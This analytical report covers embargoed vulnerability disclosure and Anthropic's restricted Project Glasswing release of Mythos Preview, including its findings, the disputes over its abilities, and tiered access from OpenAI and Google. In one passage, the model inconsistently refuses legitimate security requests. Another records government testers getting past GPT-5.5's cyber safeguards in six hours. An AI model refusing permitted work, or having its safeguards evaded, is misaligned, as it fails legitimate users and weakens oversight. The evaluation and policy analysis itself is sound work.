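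CERT/CC's practice is to tell more organisations than the chipmakers did. Over 30 years and tens of thousands of cases, Manion knew of only a few leaks by organisations that CERT/CC had privately notified. That is evidence that a larger group can keep a flaw secret, but the flaws in most of those cases were much less interesting to outsiders than one affecting nearly every computer. He also warned that telling more organisations requires a shorter embargo. Even Microsoft's program for warning governments would have failed here, because it gave qualifying governments five days' notice of disclosures, and the news of Meltdown and Spectre came out six days early.

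Arm gave more warning when another variant of the flaws emerged later in 2018. It told the affected users of its finished designs about a month before publication and briefed the Department of Homeland Security in advance. Kim said Arm had decided to involve the government after looking at emerging industry practice and talking to members of Congress.

### Microsoft's Active Protections Program

The chipmakers formed their group for one emergency, but Microsoft has run a permanent one since 2008. Its Active Protections Program (MAPP) gives security companies technical details of vulnerabilities shortly before Microsoft releases the patches. Makers of antivirus or intrusion-detection software can then update their products to recognise attacks by the time the patch is out. This helps customers who patch slowly, since the products can block some attacks in the meantime. But members don't fix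 the flaw themselves, so each one adds a possible source of leaks without speeding up the patch.

In March 2012 Microsoft patched a serious flaw in Remote Desktop, the Windows feature for controlling a computer remotely. Within days, code that crashed unpatched machines appeared on a Chinese website. Luigi Auriemma, the Italian researcher who had found the flaw, recognised that the code contained data he had written to demonstrate it. Microsoft had received that data through a program that buys vulnerabilities from researchers, and had shared it with MAPP members. In May Microsoft expelled a Chinese member, Hangzhou DPTech Technologies, for breaking its confidentiality agreement.

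The 2012 leak was traceable because the published code contained recognisable material, but a suspected leak in 2025 was much harder to prove. In May of that year, a researcher at a hacking contest in Berlin broke into SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents inside organisations. Microsoft released patches on 8 July, but attackers had begun trying to exploit the flaws the day before, and they soon found ways around the patches. Microsoft attributed the attacks to three groups based in China, two of which it linked to the state. An executive at the Zero Day Initiative, which ran the contest, said that MAPP members had received notices on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July, and suspected that a member had leaked the details.

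The timing fits a leak but doesn't establish one. The contest had already made it public that SharePoint was vulnerable, so a capable team could have looked for the flaw independently. Microsoft did not publicly identify a culprit, but it stopped giving code that demonstrates a flaw to members in countries, including China, that require companies to report vulnerabilities to the government. Those members now get a written description instead, at the same time as the patch.

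Microsoft therefore kept the Chinese companies as members but removed most of the risk of their membership. Those companies' customers get protection a little later, but a leaked description no longer gives attackers a lead over anyone who has the patch. Under the rule, Microsoft also doesn't have to prove that a particular company leaked, which it may not have been able to do in 2025.

### The 14-day limit on the Linux distributions' list

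Companies and volunteers who package Linux for users share news of unpatched flaws on a private mailing list. To limit leaks, its rules cap embargoes at 14 days, with less than seven preferred where possible. A researcher who wants more time has to work with the developers of the affected program first and come to the list later. Members may use the information only to prepare fixes for their own users. When the embargo ends, the person who reported the flaw must describe it on a public list.

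This design shares a secret only when a fix is nearly ready, because a secret shared by many organisations won't last. It also gives small distributions the same notice as large ones. The planned Meltdown and Spectre embargo was about sixteen times as long as the list permits, so the chipmakers could not have used the list in June 2017. They could have used it in the last week of December, once the main fixes existed, which would have given the distributions some time to prepare together.

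A short embargo does little for a flaw that takes months to repair. It works best as the last stage of a longer process, in which a few vendors develop the fix and a much larger group then gets a week or two to test and package it. The larger group, however, has no say in the fix. A distribution that discovers on day ten of a two-week embargo that the patch breaks its software has four days left to solve the problem.

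### From one flaw to a model that finds many

Some of this applies to giving defenders early access to an AI model. The choice of partners decides whose users are ready on the first day, and large companies tend to be chosen first because they can repair the most. If the partners maintain open-source software, outsiders can work out the flaws from their patches, even if nobody leaks access to the model.

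An attacker who learns of a vulnerability from a leak keeps that knowledge, but a patch eventually makes it worthless on updated machines. An attacker who instead gains access to a hosted model can use it to find vulnerabilities that no vendor has heard of, until the developer notices and cuts off the account.

It is also harder to choose who should get early access to a model. The chipmakers knew the flaw and could use the supply chain to list the companies whose products contained it, though they still missed some. A model may find its worst flaw in a program whose vendor nobody thought to include, and the developer or its partners must then contact that vendor and begin a separate disclosure. One period of early access can therefore start thousands of embargoes, each with its own patch and deadline.

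An embargo usually has an obvious end, because the parties can see whether the patch is ready. The end is less obvious with an AI model, because patching one flaw reveals little about how many others the model could still find. A fixed release date could push defenders to work faster, much as the deadline in Arora and colleagues' model pushes a vendor. But that deadline works because the vendor knows about the flaw and is worse off if it ignores it. A maintainer outside the program may not know about either the flaw or the deadline.

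Under an ordinary embargo, most attackers start without knowing where the flaw is, which Landolt and colleagues call the defender's information advantage. They argue that AI agents erode this advantage because many people can now find the same flaw independently and cheaply. In 2017, a few research groups found Meltdown within about six months of Horn's report. If a model can find such a flaw for its first users, anyone who gets the model at general release can ask it to look in the same place.

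## Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. In the launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic wrote that it did not plan to make the model generally available. It hoped to release models of similar ability eventually, once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs, and it intended to try those safeguards first on a less dangerous model. Until then, only organisations that Anthropic had chosen could use Mythos Preview.

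### Members, money and terms

Eleven organisations joined Anthropic as named partners. Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft and Apple run large cloud services or write the operating systems on most people's computers and phones. Broadcom, Cisco and Nvidia make chips and network equipment, while CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security products. The other two were the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects. Anthropic also admitted more than 40 unnamed organisations that build or maintain critical software. Many partners had been using the model for several weeks before the project became public.

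Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits for running the model, after which members would pay for their use. It also donated $4 million to open-source organisations, with $2.5 million going to Alpha-Omega and the Open Source Security Foundation through the Linux Foundation, and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation. The credits cover using the model to search code or draft patches, but not the time volunteers spend reviewing the results.

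Members could scan their own software and the open-source software they relied on. Anthropic also expected them to test finished programs without looking at the source code, and to stage practice attacks on their own systems. Cloudflare, a member that carries and protects traffic for millions of websites, reported in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that the members' version of the model lacked the extra safeguards in Anthropic's public models. The model still refused some legitimate requests, but not consistently. It once refused to look for flaws in a project, then did so after an unrelated change to the project's environment, although the code was the same. To prevent misuse, Anthropic therefore relied heavily on its choice of members and its agreements with them.

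Those agreements also limited what members could tell outsiders. *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others* (Babu, 2026) quotes a company spokesperson who said the partners had asked for confidentiality because they were about to share sensitive findings and worried that attackers would target them. That justifies secrecy about an unpatched flaw in a bank's own systems, but the same terms could stop one company from warning another that ran the same software. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, made this objection in a letter to Anthropic's chief executive on 18 May, Quartz (2026) reported. Anthropic had begun to loosen the terms the week before. Members could now say that they belonged to the programme and share findings, tools and code with other companies, regulators, maintainers or the public, if they followed responsible disclosure norms.

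### The June expansion

On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more members, for a total of roughly 200. The new organisations were based in more than 15 countries and included companies in power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware, sectors that had few members in the first group. Anthropic did not publish their names, but SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cited a Financial Times report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had received access.

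Anthropic chose organisations where a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before using the model.

These conditions closely resemble the criticality and maturity that IAPS had proposed measuring a year earlier. A town's water company might well fail both. But many of the new members were vendors whose code other organisations depend on, so the company could still benefit if its supplier was a member.

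Anthropic worked with the US government on the expansion. In October, Anthropic began moving Glasswing's members into the most restricted tier of a broader scheme, described in its *Cyber Verification Program*. New applicants for that tier go through an in-depth review that Anthropic conducts with the government, but existing members didn't have to reapply.

### How a finding reaches a maintainer

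While the partners examined their own systems, Anthropic used Mythos Preview to search open-source software. Carlini and colleagues describe putting a program and its source code in a container, an isolated environment with no internet connection. The model then ranks each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to contain an interesting flaw. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, while one that processes data from the internet may get a 5.

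Separate copies of the model then take different files, starting with the highest-ranked ones. Each copy gets a short instruction to find a vulnerability. It reads the code, guesses where a flaw might be and runs the program to test the guess. If the test succeeds, it writes a report with an exploit and instructions for reproducing the problem. Another copy then reads the report and discards flaws that are real but would affect almost nobody.

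A thousand of these runs on the operating system OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen findings. The most serious was a 27-year-old flaw that let a remote attacker crash any machine that accepted a connection. The run that found it cost less than $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would find it.

People do the next stage, which is much slower. Six outside security firms, or occasionally Anthropic's own staff, reproduce each flaw, reassess its severity, check whether a fix already exists, and write a report for the maintainer. Under Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, the company includes a suggested patch where it has one and tries to agree on a manageable pace with maintainers before sending a project many reports. Some maintainers ask for the unchecked findings instead, and Anthropic sends those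 directly.

The maintainer then writes or adapts a patch and releases it. For flaws reported in 2026, Anthropic normally publishes the details after 90 days, or about 45 days after a patch if the patch comes sooner. In the meantime, it publishes a cryptographic hash of each finding, a short code computed from the full report. When the report comes out, anyone can recompute the code to check that Anthropic hasn't altered the text, though a match doesn't show that the flaw was real or serious.

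One finding that has gone through all these stages is a flaw in wolfSSL, a cryptography library used in billions of devices. Mythos Preview built an exploit that could forge the certificates websites use to prove their identity, so a fake bank site would look genuine. The library now has a patch, but manufacturers still have to adopt it in their devices.

### The results in May

Anthropic had promised a public report within 90 days and published one after 45, on 22 May. The report, *Project Glasswing* (2026), said that the partners had together found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities in their software, most of them finding hundreds each. Anthropic gave no total for how many the partners had patched, and withheld most details to protect users. There were some indirect signs of patching, such as a Palo Alto Networks release with more than five times the usual number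 of patches.

The open-source figures are more informative because Anthropic reported how many findings reached each stage. It had scanned more than 1,000 projects.

| Stage | Findings | What the number covers |
|---|---|---|
| Model flagged a flaw | 23,019 | All severities |
| Model rated it high or critical | 6,202 | 27% of all flagged findings |
| Reviewers checked it | 1,752 | 28% of those the model rated high or critical |
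| Reviewers confirmed it was real | 1,587 | 90.6% of those checked |
| Reviewers confirmed it was high or critical | 1,094 | 62.4% of those checked |
| Anthropic told the maintainer | 530 | High or critical only, including some unchecked reports |
| Maintainer patched it | 75 | 14% of those 530 |

Anthropic applied the 62.4% to all 6,202 findings and estimated that nearly 3,900 would turn out to be real and severe. The estimate is reasonable if the findings that reviewers checked are typical of the rest, but too high if reviewers started with the most convincing ones.

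The model's severity ratings also looked better in the first, smaller sample. In April, Carlini and colleagues reported that human reviewers had agreed exactly with the model on 89% of 198 reports. Of the flaws that reviewers had confirmed as real by May, they rated only 69% high or critical, although the model had given all of them one of those ratings. Maintainers were stricter still. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, reported that among published findings that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical and maintainers rated 51.3% that way.

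By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 vulnerabilities of all severities to the maintainers of 281 projects and knew of 97 patches, according to dashboard text that Coopersmith (2026) copied to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. About 70% of those reports had gone to maintainers unchecked. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier gave the small number of patches as one reason he distrusted the data.

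Anthropic offered three reasons for the low number. Most maintainers were still early in their 90 days, some had probably fixed flaws without announcing it, and many had more reports than they could handle.

### Mozilla's 271 flaws

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, turned findings into patches much faster. It was not one of the named launch partners, but it had been working with Anthropic since February. Claude Opus 4.6 first found 22 vulnerabilities in two weeks, 14 of which Mozilla rated as high severity (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026, *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security*). Mozilla then tried an early version of Mythos Preview. Firefox 150, released in April, fixed 271 vulnerabilities that the model had identified, according to Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*.

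Mozilla's later account, *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), rated 180 of these as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. A high rating means that normal behaviour, such as visiting a web page, could trigger the flaw. An attacker would usually still have to combine it with other flaws to take over a computer, because Firefox runs each website in a sandbox, a process with limited access to the rest of the machine. Mozilla rarely builds exploits to test which flaws attackers could use in practice, because it would rather spend the time finding and fixing more of them.

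Its engineers first watched the model work and adjusted the instructions they gave it. They then ran many copies at once, each searching a particular file and writing tests to check whether suspected flaws were real. They also built software to remove duplicates and track each flaw through to a release.

Mozilla developed this system with Opus 4.6 and switched to Mythos Preview when it became available. Anthropic pointed out that Mythos Preview found more than ten times as many flaws as Opus 4.6 had found for Firefox 148. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the model, because Mozilla had also become much better at using such models and credited both changes for its results.

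The repairs took a lot of human work. Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws in April, including those from other sources, compared with 20 to 30 a month during 2025. More than 100 people contributed code, and others tested the fixes and managed the releases. Mozilla described long days over several months, even with a paid team that knew the code and set its own release schedule.

Mozilla had seen no flaw that an elite human researcher couldn't have found, and concluded that the number of flaws was finite and that defenders could eventually find them all. By May it still hadn't found all the hidden flaws in Firefox. It planned to have models check new code as programmers submitted it, which would help keep the number of flaws from growing again.

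### Cloudflare's experience

Cloudflare ran Mythos Preview on more than 50 of its code repositories. The model found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Anthropic reported that Cloudflare's team considered the model's false alarm rate better than that of human testers.

The model's search was unfocused when it was asked to find vulnerabilities in a whole repository, so Cloudflare divided the work among agents. One agent reads the repository and describes how its parts fit together. About 50 others then search in parallel, each for one kind of attack in a small area of the code. A separate agent tries to disprove every finding. For flaws in shared code, further agents check whether input from an outside attacker could reach the flaw. Cloudflare considers this check the most important stage.

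Models that were older or from other companies found a fair number of the same bugs when Cloudflare put them through this process. They usually stopped before combining several small flaws into a working attack, which Mythos Preview could often do. Having a working attack also made its reports easier to act on, because engineers spent less time deciding whether a finding was real.

Cloudflare had more trouble with repairs. When it let the model write patches, a few fixed the original bug but broke something else the code depended on. Some security teams had told Cloudflare that they now aimed to install a patch within two hours of a flaw's publication. Cloudflare thought this was unrealistic for software that takes a day to test, since skipping the tests can introduce worse bugs. It advised companies to also limit what an attacker can do with a flaw, for example by blocking outside access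 to it or separating parts of an application from one another. Mozilla had seen this work in Firefox, where the model repeatedly tried to escape the sandbox by a route researchers had used in earlier years, but failed because Mozilla had redesigned that part of the browser.

### From finding to fixing

Anthropic concluded in May that people could no longer verify, report and patch flaws as fast as AI found them. Some open-source maintainers had asked the company to slow down because they needed more time to write patches.

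The number of vulnerabilities that get patched seems to depend more on who owns the code than on the strength of the model. In three weeks, businesses used Claude Security, a new product running the weaker public model Claude Opus 4.7, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. That was over twenty times the number of open-source patches Anthropic could count from its own reports. Anthropic explained that the businesses were fixing their own code, while open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers and a formal disclosure process. The comparison is rough because the flaws may have differed in difficulty.

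By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities to 680 open-source projects and knew of 629 patches, about 12%. The 90-day period explains only part of the delay. Maintainers had heard about 1,596 of the flaws by 22 May. Even if all 629 patches were for those flaws, about 60% of them would still have had no known patch more than five months later. Some reports were false alarms or duplicates that needed no patch. Anthropic had just lowered some totals after finding many duplicates (*About this dashboard*, 2026).

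Anthropic also had a backlog. Its models had produced 37,966 candidate vulnerabilities by November, and the outside firms had reviewed 6,376. They confirmed 6,009 as real, but only 1,862 findings had reached maintainers by this route. Some of the rest were already known, and Anthropic said many others were waiting because it and the firms lacked the capacity to report them.

Anthropic had also sent 3,225 findings, almost two-thirds of all its reports, directly to maintainers without the firms' check. In April, Carlini and colleagues had expected that they might eventually have to make human review less strict, and promised to announce any such change in advance. Direct reports reach maintainers sooner, but maintainers then have to work out which ones are false. In May, Anthropic had said that maintainers requested these reports, but by November it gave such requests as only one of its reasons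 for sending them.

Anthropic changed what it offered as the backlog grew. In May it partnered with Alpha-Omega to help maintainers process reports, and began sharing its partners' search tools with other security teams. In June it said it would gradually move its support from finding vulnerabilities to disclosing them, fixing them, and getting the patches installed. Partners were already using Mythos Preview to write patches and check new code before release.

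In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced a $35 million fund for organisations that patch open-source software or automate patching. The fund again consists of credits for using Claude, which could help a foundation write patches for many projects at once, but maintainers still have to find time to review them. In the same announcement, Anthropic made a successor to Mythos Preview available in Claude Security, where customers receive a list of flaws and suggested fixes but cannot give the model other instructions.

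Anthropic also intends to shorten its 90-day disclosure deadline for flaws reported from 1 January 2027. It would publish high and critical flaws after 30 days and others after 45, or when a patch comes out if that is sooner. Maintainers who are making progress could get another 14 days. A shorter deadline doesn't mean volunteers have more time to write patches. Anthropic said in May that severe flaws took two weeks to patch on average, which would fit within 30 days. But that average can only include flaws that had already been patched, and these may have been the easier ones.

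### The largest firms first

Some lawmakers and others objected that Glasswing put smaller organisations at a disadvantage. The first named partners included several of the world's richest companies, which already had large security teams. A regional hospital, for example, did not have access to the model, and the original terms did not guarantee that a member could warn it about a flaw.

Anthropic replied that the first partners maintain software that huge numbers of other organisations use, so fixing it protects billions of people who never use the model. The argument is strong for partners such as Apple and Microsoft, because their customers cannot patch the software themselves.

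The argument is weaker for members whose software stays inside the company. When JPMorganChase repairs its own systems, it protects its customers, but a small bank with different software gains nothing directly. Quartz reported that American banks with access were passing findings to community and regional banks, which helps where the banks use the same suppliers or make similar mistakes. Early access could also give CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks a commercial advantage over security companies outside the programme.

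Specialised software is a harder problem. A small company might make the records system for a few hundred clinics. That is too few to meet the 100-million-person estimate, and no larger vendor could patch the system for the company. Anthropic acknowledged in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber capabilities. It also expected many other AI companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months.

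## The dispute over Mythos Preview's abilities and Anthropic's motives

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because it considered the model far better at finding and exploiting flaws than anything attackers could already use. Few outsiders could check this claim in April 2026, and security companies disagreed about it within days. *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Signals Potential AI-Driven Shift in Cybersecurity* (Underhill, 2026) quotes one executive who thought the model materially changed the economics of break-ins and another, Steven Swift of Suzu Labs, who said Anthropic had a reputation for exaggerating its models' abilities. In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, Schneier and David Lie complained that the public had seen a "highlight reel" of successes but not the number of false alarms.

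Other critics asked what Anthropic stood to gain. The two complaints are connected because a company that profits when its model seems dangerous has a reason to exaggerate the danger.

### Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute

Tests by the AI Security Institute (AISI) are some of the most useful evidence of Mythos Preview's abilities, because AISI is a government body with no security product to sell. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In the simpler kind, a model has to break into a small system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview solved 73% of the expert-level tests of this kind. No model could solve any of them before April 2025.

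The harder kind of test uses a cyber range, a simulated computer network. In a range called "The Last Ones", the model has to complete 32 steps to take over a company's network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, and did so in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6.

No staff or software defended the simulated company, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it initial access. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

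OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which anyone could use, soon achieved nearly the same results. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, it solved 71.4% of the expert puzzles in AISI's updated comparison and Mythos Preview solved 68.6%, a difference within the margin of error. GPT-5.5 also finished "The Last Ones" in 2 of 10 attempts. AISI's researchers took six hours to develop a way past its safeguards against malicious cyber requests. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but AISI could not verify the final version. The Decoder suggested that Anthropic's extra caution may have been unnecessary.

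That comparison used an early version of Mythos Preview. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version had finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts, while GPT-5.5 now finished it in 3. The newer version was also the first model to finish "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on an industrial control system, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. With only ten attempts per model, luck could explain either gap, but both favour Mythos Preview.

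### Exploiting flaws and finding them

*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, reviewed the public evidence in June and treated finding flaws and exploiting them as separate abilities. It combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which measured how well a model builds exploits, into one index. On this index, the version of Mythos Preview that Glasswing's members used was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. If the trend had continued, an ordinary model would have reached Mythos Preview's level around November.

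Some individual tests show a much larger gap. In ExploitBench, models are given descriptions of 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code, and try to write exploits for them. Mythos Preview gained full control, the most severe result, on 16 to 18 of them and GPT-5.5 on one or two, according to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay by a security tester. In a similar test on Firefox, Anthropic counted 181 working exploits from Mythos Preview, while Opus 4.6 had produced two in several hundred attempts.

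Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws. Reports of high-severity and critical vulnerabilities at 21 notable organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing had paid for far more searching than usual, and an older model might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. XBOW, a security company with access to the model, did find it substantially better than earlier models at spotting possible vulnerabilities, especially when it could read the source code.

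The best-known disappointment was curl, a program that transfers data over the internet. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026) reported only one confirmed flaw, of low severity. Other AI tools had already found a dozen or more. Epoch AI took this as a sign that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws. The essay's author replied that curl is unusually well audited and does far less than a browser, and that the hundreds of flaws found in Firefox are evidence against that reading.

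Both explanations could be true, since a stronger model has little left to find in a program that weaker models have searched thoroughly. Neither explains much about the typical program, which nobody has audited as carefully as curl.

Anthropic's tools continued to overrate flaws in curl. In November its free scanning service reported 45 vulnerabilities to the project. Stenberg wrote in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the maintainers had confirmed five, all of low severity, and classed another 36 as ordinary bugs. He didn't know which model the service used, so the results are weak evidence about Mythos Preview.

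### Small models and the same flaws

Days after the announcement, the security start-up AISLE tested whether much cheaper models could recognise the flaws Anthropic had publicised. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort gave eight models the faulty function from the FreeBSD operating system, and all eight spotted the flaw. The smallest model cost $0.11 per million tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. Only one model fully explained a subtler flaw in OpenBSD, even though the prompt hinted at the cause.

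These models were given the right code. Someone searching a whole program doesn't know which function to show the model, and has to check every false alarm from the others. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an operating system has 35,000 files, 20 of which contain a serious flaw. A model that catches all 20 but wrongly flags 10% of the sound files produces about 3,500 false alarms. At an hour each, one engineer would need nearly two years to check them. A model that catches all 20 but wrongly flags only 0.1% produces about 35 false alarms, which take a week to check. Both models would get the same score on a test that contains only faulty code.

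A reader suggested that Fort also try the repaired FreeBSD code. Three of the six models in that test still reported a vulnerability every time, and only one was right about both the original and repaired code in every run.

The security company Semgrep measured how much it helps to narrow the search. In *Needles and haystacks* (2026), it gave models either the whole file containing a flaw or just the faulty function. Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* describes a third method, in which the model divided the file into parts and separate copies of the model then searched each part. The table shows how often two public models found each flaw. Semgrep's figures include partly correct explanations, while Vidoc's include only those that identified the right underlying cause.

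| What the model received | FreeBSD, Opus 4.6 | FreeBSD, GPT-5.4 | OpenBSD, Opus 4.6 | OpenBSD, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole file (Semgrep) | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Faulty function only (Semgrep) | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Whole file, divided by the model (Vidoc) | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

Opus 4.6 went from missing the OpenBSD flaw every time to finding it every time, without anyone telling it which function to examine. Much of the ability to find flaws therefore seems to come from how people organise the search. But Vidoc still chose files that it knew contained a flaw, and the models it used only partly identified the flaws in FFmpeg and wolfSSL.

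Fort then tried a search without that help, using a simple program described in *System Over Model*. The program had a cheap model read every source file in FreeBSD's core, about 35,000 files, and then review its own findings several times. Hundreds of suspected flaws survived. AISLE examined the 30 to 40 that ranked highest and found several real bugs, some of which FreeBSD's maintainers confirmed. The work, including a scan of OpenBSD, cost under $100. Fort acknowledged that this method would probably miss many of the subtler flaws AISLE had found with its full system.

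Later work with better search systems supports Fort's main point. APNIC's *Finding zero days with any model* (2026) describes a workflow that replicated Anthropic's findings and found new zero-days with models such as Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the open-weight GLM 5.1. In August, Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* ranked Mythos 15th of 17 at finding one kind of flaw, in which a website shows a user someone else's records. An open-weight model did better for $4.29 a run. Semgrep cautioned that Mythos was searching for many kinds of flaw at once and was scored by a different method.

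Anthropic's case for withholding the model is stronger for exploits. Fort asked the small models how to attack FreeBSD but did not have them build anything, and Vidoc did not try to reproduce the full attack. The small models all understood the flaw, but none suggested splitting the oversized attack across 15 separate requests, as Mythos Preview had done. Fort thought the strongest models' real advantage might lie in this kind of engineering, though tools could narrow the gap.

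The restriction therefore kept little from attackers willing to build a good search system, but it probably did keep a better exploit writer from them for a while. It could be justified even if Mythos Preview was not a sudden leap. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos #3*, argued that the model roughly followed the existing trend, given its size and the time that had passed, but had crossed a threshold at which its cyber abilities became frightening.

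### The commercial case

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, accused Anthropic of marketing through fear. He compared its message to "we will sell you a bomb shelter for $100 million", according to Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026). The figure is slightly unfair because $100 million was the value of the credits Anthropic was giving away. But withholding a product can attract attention to it, and Stenberg called Mythos "an amazingly successful marketing stunt".

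Once the credits ran out, Anthropic would charge members $25 per million tokens that the model read and $125 per million that it wrote, five times the price of Opus 4.6. A search that read 100 million tokens and wrote 5 million would cost $3,125 with Mythos Preview and $625 with Opus 4.6. Members who had built their work around the model during the free period would have a strong reason to keep paying.

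In June Anthropic launched a successor, Mythos 5, at a lower price. LLM Reference lists it at $10 and $50 per million tokens, so the same search would cost $1,250. The first price may have included a large profit, or Mythos Preview may have been expensive to run. It is impossible to tell which without knowing Anthropic's costs. The Decoder raised another possibility, that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve everyone.

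Several partners could profit too. Amazon, Google and Microsoft offered the model to other members through their cloud services. Palo Alto Networks said models such as Mythos Preview had done a year's worth of practice attacks in under three weeks. The claim may well be accurate, but it is also good advertising for a security company with early access.

The announcement could also appeal to investors and governments. A model too dangerous to sell freely suggests that its developer is ahead of its rivals. Anthropic told governments that the new abilities were another reason for the United States and its allies to keep a decisive lead in AI. Such a lead would also benefit Anthropic, as an American AI company.

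The critics also have commercial interests. OpenAI competes with Anthropic, and AISLE, Semgrep and Vidoc sell tools for finding flaws. Vidoc ends its article by recommending its own product, and Fort titled a later post *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*. Schneier cited AISLE's research when he called Mythos marketing hype, and he apparently advises AISLE, according to the security tester's essay. These interests don't make the experiments wrong, and Fort published the models' full answers so that others could check them.

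### Anthropic's defence

Anthropic gave up sales by keeping its strongest model from most customers. How much it gave up depends on how much computing power it had to spare. The general restriction was also fairly short. *Anthropic Prices Claude Mythos 5 At $10 Per Million Tokens* reports that in June the company began selling Claude Fable 5, which passed cybersecurity requests to a weaker model.

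The donations to open-source organisations were a direct cost to Anthropic, but the credits would have cost it less than their stated value if its prices included a profit.

Anthropic's May report also included unflattering results. Few of the open-source flaws had patches, and reviewers often lowered the model's severity ratings. A company interested only in publicity would have had little reason to include either figure. The report also gave a false alarm rate, which was part of what Schneier and Lie had asked for, but only for the findings that human reviewers had checked.

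Outside evaluators AISI and Epoch AI both found a real advance, and neither relied on Anthropic's word for its main results, so their agreement is harder to explain as marketing. Their findings support the claim about the model's abilities, but they don't show that Anthropic chose the right partners or restricted access for the right length of time.

### Telling profit from caution

Restricting Mythos Preview could benefit both Anthropic and the public. Even if Anthropic did it purely for publicity, the flaws that Mozilla repaired are still gone from Firefox. Schneier and Lie accepted the restriction as evidence that Anthropic was serious, but objected to a private company deciding alone whose systems to defend first.

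The motive matters most where profit and safety conflict. A company has reason to ignore harm to other people, so Commey models a laboratory as weighing its profit against only the share of harm it bears itself. Such a company might give a large customer access before a poorer organisation with more important software, or keep a restriction after the restriction had stopped helping defenders.

Some evidence would fit either motive. If Anthropic released the model widely when a rival launched a comparable one, it might be because the restriction no longer protected anyone or because exclusivity no longer attracted customers. The model's running costs and Anthropic's spare computing power would be more informative. If Anthropic had enough capacity to sell the model widely at a profit, it gave up that profit by restricting access. It would also help to know which applicants Anthropic rejected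 and whether it gave free access to critical organisations that could not pay.

A fair comparison of models would help to separate Mythos Preview's abilities from the publicity about them. Independent testers could test Mythos Preview and older models with the same budget and search system, on the same software, which none of the models had examined before, and then publish every false alarm.

Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body might eventually be the best home for large cybersecurity projects like Glasswing. If Anthropic let such a body choose Glasswing's members, that would be fairly strong evidence of caution, because Anthropic could no longer favour its own customers.

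## Tiered release by OpenAI and Google

While Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public, OpenAI released its main models to everyone and varied how much security work each user could do with them. The public version had strict safeguards. A large group of approved defenders got the same model with fewer safeguards, and a smaller group got a version trained for security work. Google limited its specialised cyber models to several hundred partners, while the public could use similar general-purpose models. Both designs resemble Manage Access, the middle approach in the 2025 IAPS proposal.

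### From Trusted Access to Daybreak

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, two months before Project Glasswing, and later extended it to thousands of users, according to *Principles for Balancing AI Cyber Capabilities and Risks*. In mid-April, a week after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, OpenAI added GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted security professionals. The model refused fewer legitimate security requests than the public version and could analyse compiled programs without their source code, according to AlternativeTo's *OpenAI introduces GPT-5.4-Cyber, its response to Anthropic’s Mythos for cybersecurity*.

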